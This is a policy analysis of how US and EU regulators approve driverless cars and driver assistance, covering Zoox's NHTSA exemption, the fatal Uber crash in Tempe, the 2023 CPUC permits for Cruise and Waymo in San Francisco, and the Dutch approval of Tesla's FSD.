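At first Zoox tried to avoid asking for permission. It wrote to NHTSA that it had set out to design a vehicle that met all applicable standards, and in 2022 it certified that the vehicle did. NHTSA investigated whether a vehicle without driving controls could meet standards written for vehicles with them. According to Just Auto, the investigation ended in 2025 without settling the question. NHTSA instead gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the standards.

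Zoox needed a broader exemption to charge fares, and applied for one on 22 August 2025. The law lets NHTSA grant an exemption on any of four grounds, if it is also consistent with the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act. Zoox chose the ground that amounts to an equivalence test, which admits a new system if it is as safe as something already accepted. It had to show that complying with parts of eight standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA asked for more information about the vehicle, the driving system and the company's operations, and invited public comments in March 2026. On 30 July, it announced that it had accepted the equivalence argument and granted the exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, for two years from 31 July (NHTSA, 2026).

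The argument was easier to make for the equipment than for the driving. Several of the eight standards cover equipment that helps a human driver see out and operate the car, namely windscreen defrosting, wipers, mirrors and the brake pedal. An engineer can explain fairly conclusively why a car with no driver is no worse without it. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, drew the same distinction in a Reuters interview, reported in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026). He was confident that the vehicle's systems exceeded what the standards would have required of a compliant car, but the agency still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately".

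NHTSA therefore attached conditions to Zoox's authorisation. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, summarises them. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. The cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and it must be able to order the whole fleet to stop if there is imminent danger. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion.

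NHTSA has these powers over how a car drives only because Zoox left out the manual controls. It has no similar authorisation to revoke for a Waymo car with a steering wheel, although it can still investigate the car and seek a recall. An agency designing a system from scratch would be unlikely to make its authority over software depend on whether the car has manual controls.

The need for an exemption can also keep a vehicle off the road whether or not it is safe. General Motors requested one in 2018 for a car without a steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2020 without receiving a decision. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA has acknowledged that it designed the process for conventional vehicles and that the process handles automated ones poorly. A federal exemption is also not enough by itself. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported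 on the day of the announcement that Zoox still needed state and local approval to charge passengers.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with an automated test car. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator supervised it from the driver's seat. No federal or state official had assessed the system, and the law did not require anyone to.

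The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published its findings in November 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when there was still time to stop. It classified her successively as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not act for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

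That left the operator as the last safeguard. The board found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

The board also held Uber responsible. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, although people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails. It seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at the operators, and it had no dedicated safety manager or adequate procedure for assessing risks. The board listed these failings among the contributing causes and traced them to a poor safety culture.

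The board also counted Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing cause. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California, which requires a permit for testing, revoked their registrations. Arizona's governor had welcomed the company, and the state did not require it to apply for anything. An order he signed 17 days before the crash required companies to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance, but only for cars with nobody on board. He suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg died. The board criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused application process before the crash and for not creating one in the twenty months after it. It recommended that Arizona introduce one, and that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them.

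Officials could have noticed much of what the board found without an agreed test of driving ability. They could have used an application form to ask who managed safety, how many people would sit in the car and who checked that they were watching the road, and could have refused Uber if its arrangements were as poor as the board found. The form might not have been enough, since a company can write a good safety plan and ignore it. But Arizona had no such form and no power to refuse, and it intervened only after a death.

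### What the states require

The states have not converged on one approach since then. *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* (Hubbard and Starger, 2025) found that most states had done nothing to prepare for automated vehicles, and that the minority with new laws had passed inconsistent ones. In states that have done nothing, a company is in much the position Smith described, relying on old codes and on officials' willingness to interpret them generously.

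From 2017, a company could run driverless cars in Texas without a permit if the cars met conditions such as being insured and capable of obeying traffic law. Under a newer law that came fully into force in May 2026, a company needs an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before it runs vehicles commercially with nobody on board. The application rests largely on the company's own statements, for example that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop if the automation fails, so Texas officials still do not examine how well a car drives before allowing it to operate. However, they can now suspend or revoke the authorisation if a company's vehicles endanger people. Arizona had no such authorisation to withdraw for Uber's test cars in 2018.

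Trucks have made these differences more important because they cross state lines. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, runs ten routes, including one from Fort Worth to Phoenix, and planned to have about 200 trucks without drivers by the end of 2026, according to Fischer (2026) in *Green Lights and Red Flags*. States writing rules for such trucks are facing public wariness, opposition and lawsuits, Chenoweth (2026) reported in August in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

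A local government can also keep driverless cars out for reasons that have little to do with their driving, because elected legislators, unlike an agency, need no statutory ground to do so. The District of Columbia's council spent much of 2026 on a bill to allow commercial services. The revised version of 9 November would have capped each operator's fleet at 200 vehicles and given rideshare drivers the right to organise (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A week later the bill had stalled in committee amid disagreement about lost jobs as well as public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

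### Federal rules and bills in late 2026

In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels of vehicle automation, to gather data for the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the standards should meet the Safety Act's strict requirement that they be objective. The partnership is due to run until about 2029, and NHTSA would still have to propose a rule, take comments and defend its reasons.

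The agency is changing the equipment standards sooner. It has already proposed amendments to the rules on brakes, gear shifting and windscreen wiping, and intends to revise those on mirrors, lighting and controls. It says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once this work is complete. That would end the odd distinction between cars with and without pedals, and spare companies like Zoox a year of waiting. But NHTSA could then no longer use exemptions to attach conditions. If the new equipment rules take effect before there is a driving standard, a maker could certify a car with no controls and put it into service without the remote assistants, weather limits or monthly reports that NHTSA required of Zoox. The agency would also lose the data in those reports, which, according to Baker Donelson, it wanted partly to help develop the national standard.

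For now, NHTSA has to rely on persuasion and the threat of enforcement. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Fischer notes that the letter named no company and set no standard. NHTSA told developers to bring proposed solutions to meetings and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did nothing. It had no rule on emergency scenes that a company could have broken.

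A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin of California would turn that letter into enforceable requirements. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum performance standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews. Deadlines like these are easy to state objectively, so Congress could impose them before anyone works out how to measure safe driving in general.

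Congress has tried to legislate more broadly before, in 2017, when the House of Representatives passed a bill on automated vehicles but the Senate never voted on its own version. The main attempt in 2026 is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill that leaders of both parties on the House transportation committee introduced in May (NACo, 2026). The draft covers commercial vehicles such as trucks, and would require the manufacturer to prepare a safety case that the automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. Manufacturers would therefore have to show that their vehicles drive safely, which the 1966 Act never required. They would also have to describe the operating domain, their testing and how the vehicle detects pedestrians and cyclists, but they would still have no agreed method for proving that it is at least as safe as a vehicle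 with a human driver.

The Transportation Department also asked Congress in July for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, along with higher limits on exempted vehicles and mandatory safety management systems. Companies complain about rules that differ between states, and a single national rule would solve this. But if Congress overrode the state rules before NHTSA had a driving standard, cars in the programme could avoid state permit requirements without having to pass a federal driving test instead.

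None of this was law by mid-November. Baker Donelson said during the summer that the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. On 18 November, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that campaigners were petitioning House Democrats to abandon the transportation bill, and that the party's incoming leader on transportation had discouraged hopes of a better one.

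## Robotaxi permits in San Francisco, 2023

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, but a company that wants to sell driverless rides in California also needs two state permits. One comes from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger services as well as utilities. On 10 August 2023 it approved paid driverless service throughout San Francisco for Waymo and for General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. City agencies had objected that driverless cars were blocking buses and fire engines. The CPUC agreed that this was hazardous, but found that both companies had met its requirements.

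Before the vote, Cruise and Waymo could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. According to a CPUC press release (2023), Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Waymo could charge only if a safety driver was on board. After the vote, both could charge throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. Because free rides were already allowed, a refusal would not have taken the cars off the streets, though it would probably have slowed their spread. In July, Cruise's chief executive had told investors that the company had 390 driverless cars and would have several times as many within six months.

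### The two permits

The first permit comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, state law makes the DMV responsible for deciding whether automated vehicles may use public roads, and for any performance standards needed to make them safe. The manufacturer proposes an operating domain and the DMV approves it. The CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) quotes one condition, that the manufacturer has tested its vehicles and "is satisfied, based on the results of the tests and validations", that they are safe to deploy. This condition relies on the manufacturer's own judgement and sets no pass mark. The DMV approved Waymo's operating domain in November 2022 and Cruise's larger one in December, and the CPUC voted in August 2023.

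The CPUC itself set the conditions for the second permit in a November 2020 decision. According to the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023), a company had to hold the DMV permit, operate a representative vehicle on California roads for at least 30 days, and tell passengers that the car had no driver. It also had to submit a passenger safety plan explaining how passengers, including disabled passengers, would find the right car, get in and out safely, reach the company during a ride and make complaints. The plan also had to describe how the company would reduce the risks of riding without a driver and respond to dangers such as a hostile person outside the car. The company did not have to include evidence of how often its cars crashed or stopped in traffic.

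CPUC staff checked whether the plan covered every required topic and whether its methods for protecting passengers were reasonable. The second test gave them some room to judge the company's procedures, but not its cars' driving record. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) acknowledges that the 2020 decision set no specific criteria for operational performance and did not make approval depend on past performance. The CPUC had considered targets in 2020 but put them off until the industry was more mature. Staff could therefore reject a plan for omitting a topic, but they had no threshold for rejecting a company because its cars had blocked fire engines.

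In 2022 the CPUC first let Cruise charge for driverless rides, using 30 cars at night outside the downtown core. It warned then that the company's safety plan "may be insufficient if its deployment scale and scope change", according to comments by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and trams. For the expansion, Cruise submitted a revised plan that included improvements to its app and more detail about pick-ups and railway crossings. CPUC staff found this plan complete and generally reasonable.

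### What San Francisco reported

The SFMTA and two other local agencies protested against both applications in early 2023. They had counted 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars reported in emergency calls between 29 May and 31 December 2022. The large majority involved Cruise cars. One Cruise car had blocked a fire engine on its way to a major fire, and another had run over a hose that firefighters were using. A car can drag an empty hose and sweep firefighters off their feet, or burst a full one and cut off the water.

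By June 2023 the city had logged almost 600 incidents over about a year, including unexpected stops, erratic driving and traffic violations, according to the SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023). By 7 August, three days before the vote, fire department staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the CPUC that day that a fire can double in size in one minute. Her deputy said crews had to phone the company or talk to its remote staff through the car's window to move a car, and that most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls.

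These figures show that the cars often got in the way. They are less useful for judging how dangerous the cars were, because the city's log mixed nuisances with serious hazards and depended on who happened to call. In mid-August 2023, Transport Topics' *San Francisco Wants Halt to Cruise, Waymo Expansion Ruling* reported that neither company's cars had been responsible for a severe injury or a death.

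The city also compared crash rates and concluded, from four collisions over an estimated 790,000 miles, that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than average human drivers. The CPUC rejected the analysis because it considered less than a million miles too little to compare with a national average, especially one that mixes city streets with rural roads. It also objected that a safety driver was present in three of the collisions, and that in three the other party rear-ended the Cruise car.

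The second reason is stronger. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 790,000 miles would produce about 0.6 injuries on average, and four would rarely occur by chance. So the short distance alone did not make the result meaningless. But only one of the four collisions happened without a safety driver on board, and at the human rate, at least one injury would occur in 790,000 miles nearly half the time.

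The CPUC was less strict about evidence in Cruise's favour. It found that Cruise had a "good safety record" because the company had reported only five collisions under its existing permit for paid driverless rides, none with injuries. The five presumably exclude a driverless Cruise crash in June 2022, described in an appendix to the same resolution, after which people in both cars were treated for minor injuries. The record was also too short to show whether Cruise was safe or dangerous. By the 3/n rule, even 790,000 miles without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about five times the human rate.

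### Why staff ruled the protest improper

The companies applied by "advice letter", a procedure borrowed from utility regulation. It gives a quick review to requests that the CPUC does not expect to be controversial or to raise important policy questions. Anyone may protest, but only on six grounds, which the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out:

1. The applicant did not give proper notice.
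2. Approval would break a statute or a CPUC order, or lacks the authority the applicant claims for it.
3. The application contains material errors or omissions.
4. The same request is already before the CPUC in a formal proceeding.
5. The request needs a formal hearing, or does not suit the advice letter process for some other reason.
6. The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, unless deciding this would reopen an earlier CPUC order.

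A protest also may not rest purely on policy objections.

San Francisco objected on the last two grounds. It argued that the expansion was "unreasonable in light of the Cruise AV performance record", and that the stops raised questions the CPUC had not considered in 2020 and should now address in workshops and a formal rulemaking. It wanted the companies to publish measures of their readiness at least 30 days before any approval. It also wanted to keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and to have the fleets grow only in steps.

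Staff decided that these arguments would reopen the 2020 decision, in which the CPUC had declined to set performance targets or require companies to expand in stages. By that reasoning, anyone who wanted to refuse Cruise because of its performance was objecting to the 2020 decision. The exception in the sixth ground therefore excluded most objections under that ground, because the 2020 decision had left out the subject that the city thought made the request unreasonable. The Cruise resolution does not separately explain why the fifth ground failed.

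Staff treated the protest as an ordinary comment, so the CPUC still discussed it. The commissioners found that unplanned stops and mistakes around emergency crews create hazards, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" rather than a set of facts robust enough to change the outcome. Better facts would have had to come from the companies, but the CPUC did not require them to report unplanned stops. The CPUC knew about this gap, and on 25 May, two weeks after staff circulated the draft approvals, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma began work on new reporting requirements in the *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling on Development of New Data Reporting Requirements* (2023). The CPUC voted on the permits before adopting any of these requirements.

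The companies replied that they had met every requirement and that the city was raising policy objections. They added that other authorities were responsible for the city's concerns, since the DMV judged how well the cars drove and cities could enforce traffic law. The CPUC agreed on both points. But according to the SFMTA, San Francisco's police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because in California such a ticket is technically a form of arrest and a driver has to sign it. The DMV had also approved the operating domains before most of the reports came in.

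### The vote

The commissioners approved both applications by three votes to one. John Reynolds voted in favour. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), he had been a lawyer at Cruise and had recused himself from decisions about automated vehicles only for his first year as a commissioner. He told the meeting that the applications were up for decision "because these carriers satisfy our rules". The two commissioners who voted with him gave the same reason.

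Reynolds also said in the CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" (autonomous vehicles) against human drivers, although he believed they could make roads safer. Together, his two statements closely match the pattern the York programme described.

Shiroma voted against the permits and wanted to delay the decision. She called it "short-sighted" to conclude that both companies had good safety records, and said the CPUC needed a better explanation of why the incidents were happening.

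### Whether the duty to protect safety was a ground for refusal

In September 2023 the city asked the CPUC to rehear both cases, arguing that the commission had been free to refuse the permits. The state law on charter carriers, which covers robotaxis, lists promoting "carrier and public safety" among its purposes and lets the CPUC do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to regulate these carriers. The city therefore saw the 2020 conditions as a minimum that did not entitle a company to a permit. It also saw the area approved by the DMV as an upper limit, which left the CPUC free to allow a smaller one. If the commissioners thought their 2020 decision prevented this, the city argued, they should have changed it before voting.

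The city was probably right about the CPUC's powers. The CPUC lacked a ground for refusal mainly because it had not written one into its own list of criteria, which it could amend. It stated in the Cruise resolution that it could modify, suspend or revoke any permit it issued. In the Arizona water permit case, by contrast, the EPA could not add a tenth criterion because Congress had written the nine.

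But it is harder to show that the law required the CPUC to use these powers in August 2023. A general aim of promoting safety does not set a limit on how many fire engines robotaxis may block. Companies that have met the published conditions can also fairly object if an agency adds another at the final vote.

In October 2024, the CPUC answered a similar argument from Los Angeles. It called the reference to public safety part of a "preamble" and said the same section specifies what the agency must do to satisfy it, such as handling complaints promptly and acting against illegal operators. This is a narrow reading, since a regulator could do both and still allow dangerous cars on the road. But Los Angeles had not cited a specific provision that the CPUC had broken.

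On 8 November 2023, the CPUC denied San Francisco's application concerning Waymo, changing only its treatment of environmental law. The city went to court, but a state appeals court upheld Waymo's permit on 14 January 2025. The judges found no basis for concluding that the CPUC had exceeded its authority, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. They also rejected the city's comparison of crash rates because it extrapolated from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). The ruling means that the CPUC was allowed to approve Waymo, but not that it had to, or that a court would have overturned a limit on the number of cars.

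The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists Cruise's approval as stayed under another decision in November 2023. Cruise had already stopped driving by then.

### Cruise's crash and suspension

The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in the narrow streets of North Beach. A week later another collided with a fire engine that had its lights and sirens on, and the Cruise car's passenger was hurt. While the DMV investigated, it asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and the company agreed.

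On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. After the collision, the Cruise car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet at about 7 miles an hour. A Cruise official phoned a CPUC analyst the next day but left out the dragging, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*.

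The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* states that Cruise's omission made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars' safety and put the public at risk. TechCrunch's *California agency pulls Cruise's commercial robotaxi permit following DMV action* (2023) reports that the CPUC then suspended the company's authority to carry passengers.

The DMV's regulations let it suspend a permit if it judged from the performance of a company's vehicles that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The CPUC had no comparable test for granting a permit. Hundreds of reported incidents had not stopped the expansion of Cruise's cars, but they were taken off the road because of a single crash and what the company had failed to disclose about it.

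In December 2023, the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. The CPUC refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and would be "negotiating against and with itself". In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the case, a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

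### Telling the two companies apart

The CPUC applied the same test to both companies and reached the same result, although some of the evidence available before the vote suggested that the companies differed.

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC's finding on the safety plan | Complete and reasonable | Complete and reasonable |
| Share of the 92 unplanned stops | A large majority | A small minority at most |
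| Stranded cars that staff had to retrieve | 177, taking 14 minutes on average | 58, taking 10 minutes on average |
| City's position in early 2023 | Opposed the expansion as requested | Did not oppose paid service, but wanted limits |

The retrieval figures come from the companies, which released them only three days before the vote. The Waymo numbers are in the SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023). In its original protest, the SFMTA credited Waymo with seeking the city's advice for several years and addressing several of its concerns.

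None of this proves that Waymo's cars were better in August 2023. The city said it could not tell whether Waymo had fewer incidents because its cars drove better or because they drove less. If Cruise had driven three times as far as Waymo, for example, Cruise's 177 retrievals and Waymo's 58 would be almost the same rate per mile. The companies had sent operating data to the CPUC, but the public saw only redacted versions.

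A review that required mileage and a full count of stops could probably have settled this. Stops are much more common than injuries, so a few months of data might have been enough to compare the two companies, and the CPUC could have limited whichever fleet stopped more often. The counts would still have been only indirect evidence about the October crash. A car that stops in front of a bus will not necessarily drag a pedestrian, and a safety plan can't show whether a company's staff will be candid with regulators after an accident.

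### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

In March 2024 CPUC staff allowed Waymo to expand its paid rides to parts of Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002*, 2024). The approval also let the company use freeways, where it had previously tested only with a safety driver (Axios, *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways*, 2024).

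By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo's own analysis found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles, so chance is very unlikely to explain an 82% difference over 270 million. The result depends on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison, and it averages over several years of software. The record is still too short to show that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which would take slightly more than 270 million miles even if nobody died. But the analysis is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, and the commissioners had no comparable evidence in 2023.

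On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

The ban is consistent with the crash statistics, because a company can have a low injury rate over all its driving and still have a fault that appears mainly at closed roads. California could respond to that fault without calculating a crash rate, as it had with Cruise.

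### California's rules since 2023

In August 2026, the CPUC wrote that the DMV must now be satisfied that the cars "do not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death before it issues a deployment permit. This requirement gives the DMV broad grounds to refuse a permit, but it does not specify how to measure the risk or how much is unreasonable.

Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them away.

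The CPUC's own test has changed little. In January 2026 Waymo applied to serve more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle. San Diego's public transit agency protested, partly because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trams. It cited the December 2025 power cuts in San Francisco. After those cuts, the CPUC had asked companies and others how stalled robotaxis affected police and fire crews, according to the SFMTA (2026). San Francisco had warned in its 2023 rehearing application that robotaxis might stop during power cuts.

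Staff again ruled the protest improper, citing the 2023 resolutions, and referred policy concerns to a separate rulemaking. But they also made Waymo explain how it would protect passengers during major disruptions and stop children from riding alone. On 14 August 2026, staff found the revised safety plan complete and approved the expansion.

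## Tesla's driver assistance in the European Union, 2026

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a car in the European Union (EU). Type approval officially confirms that a design meets the rules, and it covers every car built to that design. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, although the software did not comply with the UN regulation for such systems. RDW relied on an article of EU law that allows new technology if the maker proves that it is at least as safe as the rules require. This gave RDW a ground for refusal that California's utilities commission lacked in 2023, but RDW had no agreed method for judging whether Tesla had proved its case.

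FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in cities and on motorways. It is driver assistance (Level 2 on the SAE scale), so the driver must supervise it and stays responsible. In autumn 2026 Tesla renamed the European version Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Why FSD did not fit UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 has covered driver assistance since September 2024. Its rules include limits on how hard a system may corner and when it may start a manoeuvre by itself. When RDW announced the Tesla approval, it pointed out that Ford already had an exemption under the same article for hands-free motorway driving.

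Older assistance systems have separate programs for sensing the surroundings, planning a path and operating the controls. FSD is "end-to-end", meaning one large machine-learning model turns sensor data into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. *ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW employees (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), gives two reasons why such a system may not meet every requirement.

One reason is that fixed limits are sometimes impractical. In an older system, engineers can write a maximum cornering force into the planning program. A learned model picks up cornering from examples of human driving, so its code contains no such number. The other reason is that traditional tests depend on repeating a manoeuvre and getting the same result. A learned model may react to small differences in light or traffic, so passing one run is weaker evidence that it will pass the next.

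Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for regulators, similarly describes FSD's driving as a continuous optimisation of probabilities that does not suit deterministic rules. It also objects that many paragraphs of the regulation limit "usability and comfort" so much that people would not adopt the system. This second objection concerns the product's appeal to customers rather than a learned model's ability to obey the rules.

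The difference matters because the exemption covers only technology that is incompatible with the rules. At least one numerical limit proved feasible. FSD could originally exceed the posted speed limit by up to 50%, and Tesla cut this to 10% in November 2026. Engineers can put a simple speed cap around a learned model without knowing how the model works.

### Article 39 and what counts as proof

The exemption is in Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on approving vehicles. Under this article the authority "shall grant" approval if the application does three things:

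1. It explains why the new technology is incompatible with the existing rules.
2. It describes the technology's effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that make it at least as safe and clean as the rules in question would.
3. It presents tests and results that prove the second point.

This wording requires the authority to approve an application that meets the conditions, as the first town's delivery-robot statute does. It also makes safety one of the conditions, as the second town's does, so an official can refuse an application that does not prove the system is safe. The York programme's explanation therefore only partly fits this case. Regulators had no agreed way to assess the system, but the law gave them a ground for rejecting it.

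Article 39 does not specify which tests count as proof or how to measure the safety that a rule provides. A rule about when drivers must hold the wheel, for example, does not specify a crash rate. The most direct comparison would be between FSD and an assistance system that complies with all of Regulation 171, but most of Tesla's studies compare FSD with people driving Teslas manually.

In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary discussion in June, RDW says it compared European test cars running FSD with recent Tesla models without it. RDW concluded that FSD was "at least as safe as" other driver assistance systems. In April it had called FSD "safer than" other systems. The comparison RDW describes involves only Teslas, so it is unclear how it supports either statement about other companies' systems.

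RDW used several kinds of evidence in place of the usual pass-or-fail tests. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list an audit of the whole company's safety management, a review of the system's safety concept, a check of Tesla's simulator, track tests, and drives on public roads that included a "driving behaviour exam". Assessors looked at both individual test cases and whether the car fulfilled a rule's purpose in real traffic.

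RDW's assessment took more than 18 months. RDW reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. This was a much closer examination of driving than Cruise or Waymo had to undergo for their California passenger permits. But RDW has not said what result would have made it refuse approval.

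### The five exemptions

Tesla asked for permission for FSD to do five things that Regulation 171 does not allow:

1. start manoeuvres by itself on motorways without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can watch them
2. do the same on other roads
3. start manoeuvres even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive or is already giving a warning
4. corner harder than the regulation permits
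5. in certain cases, exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match the surrounding traffic

The first three relax rules that keep the driver involved. They are hard to judge separately from the rest of the application because Tesla's argument that FSD is safe depends heavily on an attentive driver.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's main evidence on crashes comes from North America, where customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD between January and October 2025. The table shows how many crashes per million miles set off an airbag or similar restraint. The human-driven cars in the table are Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

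| Type of road | FSD, North America | Human drivers, North America | Human drivers, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so switching to manual control at the last second does not remove a crash from the figures. By this count, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in North America, depending on the road.

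FSD's advantage is smaller against European drivers, who crash less. Its crash rate is the same as theirs on highways, 43% lower on arterial roads and 16% lower on urban collectors. Chance could easily explain the difference on local roads. Tesla reasonably points out that this comparison disadvantages FSD, because FSD was driven on American roads and European roads are safer. Neither comparison shows how often FSD would crash in Europe.

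Tesla also quotes reductions of 71% to 90% compared with its oldest cars, which have no automatic emergency braking. These figures are less relevant to approving a new car, which will have such features with or without FSD.

Tesla discloses some of the dashboard's weaknesses. It could not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, or how complicated the driving was. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and if they tend to take over in heavy rain, crashes in the rain will count against human driving. Tesla therefore calls the results "observational associations" and not estimates of what FSD causes.

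The cars may differ too. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, the computer Tesla wanted to launch with in Europe, while the human-driven group in the crash study appears to include older models. A separate study of lane changes compares more similar cars, because it covers only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. Over seven weeks in late 2025, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while human drivers had 528 in 106 million. Drivers could still have kept the most awkward lane changes for themselves, but even a large bias would probably not explain all of such a big difference.

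### What Tesla tested in Europe

Tesla's engineering fleet drove about 1 million miles with FSD in Europe (the dashboard also lists 793,000). Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Human-driven Teslas in Europe would be expected to have about one collision over the same distance, most likely a minor one, so even if FSD were no better than those drivers, it would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

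Near misses are common enough to be more informative. On larger roads, the test cars triggered automatic emergency braking much less often than customers driving their own Teslas. On local roads the rates were about the same, with the test cars triggering it 37 times in about 54,000 miles. Tesla had trained the people in the test cars to intervene as little as possible, which makes the figures a better guide to how the software drives by itself. But a trained tester might still prevent an emergency that an ordinary owner would not.

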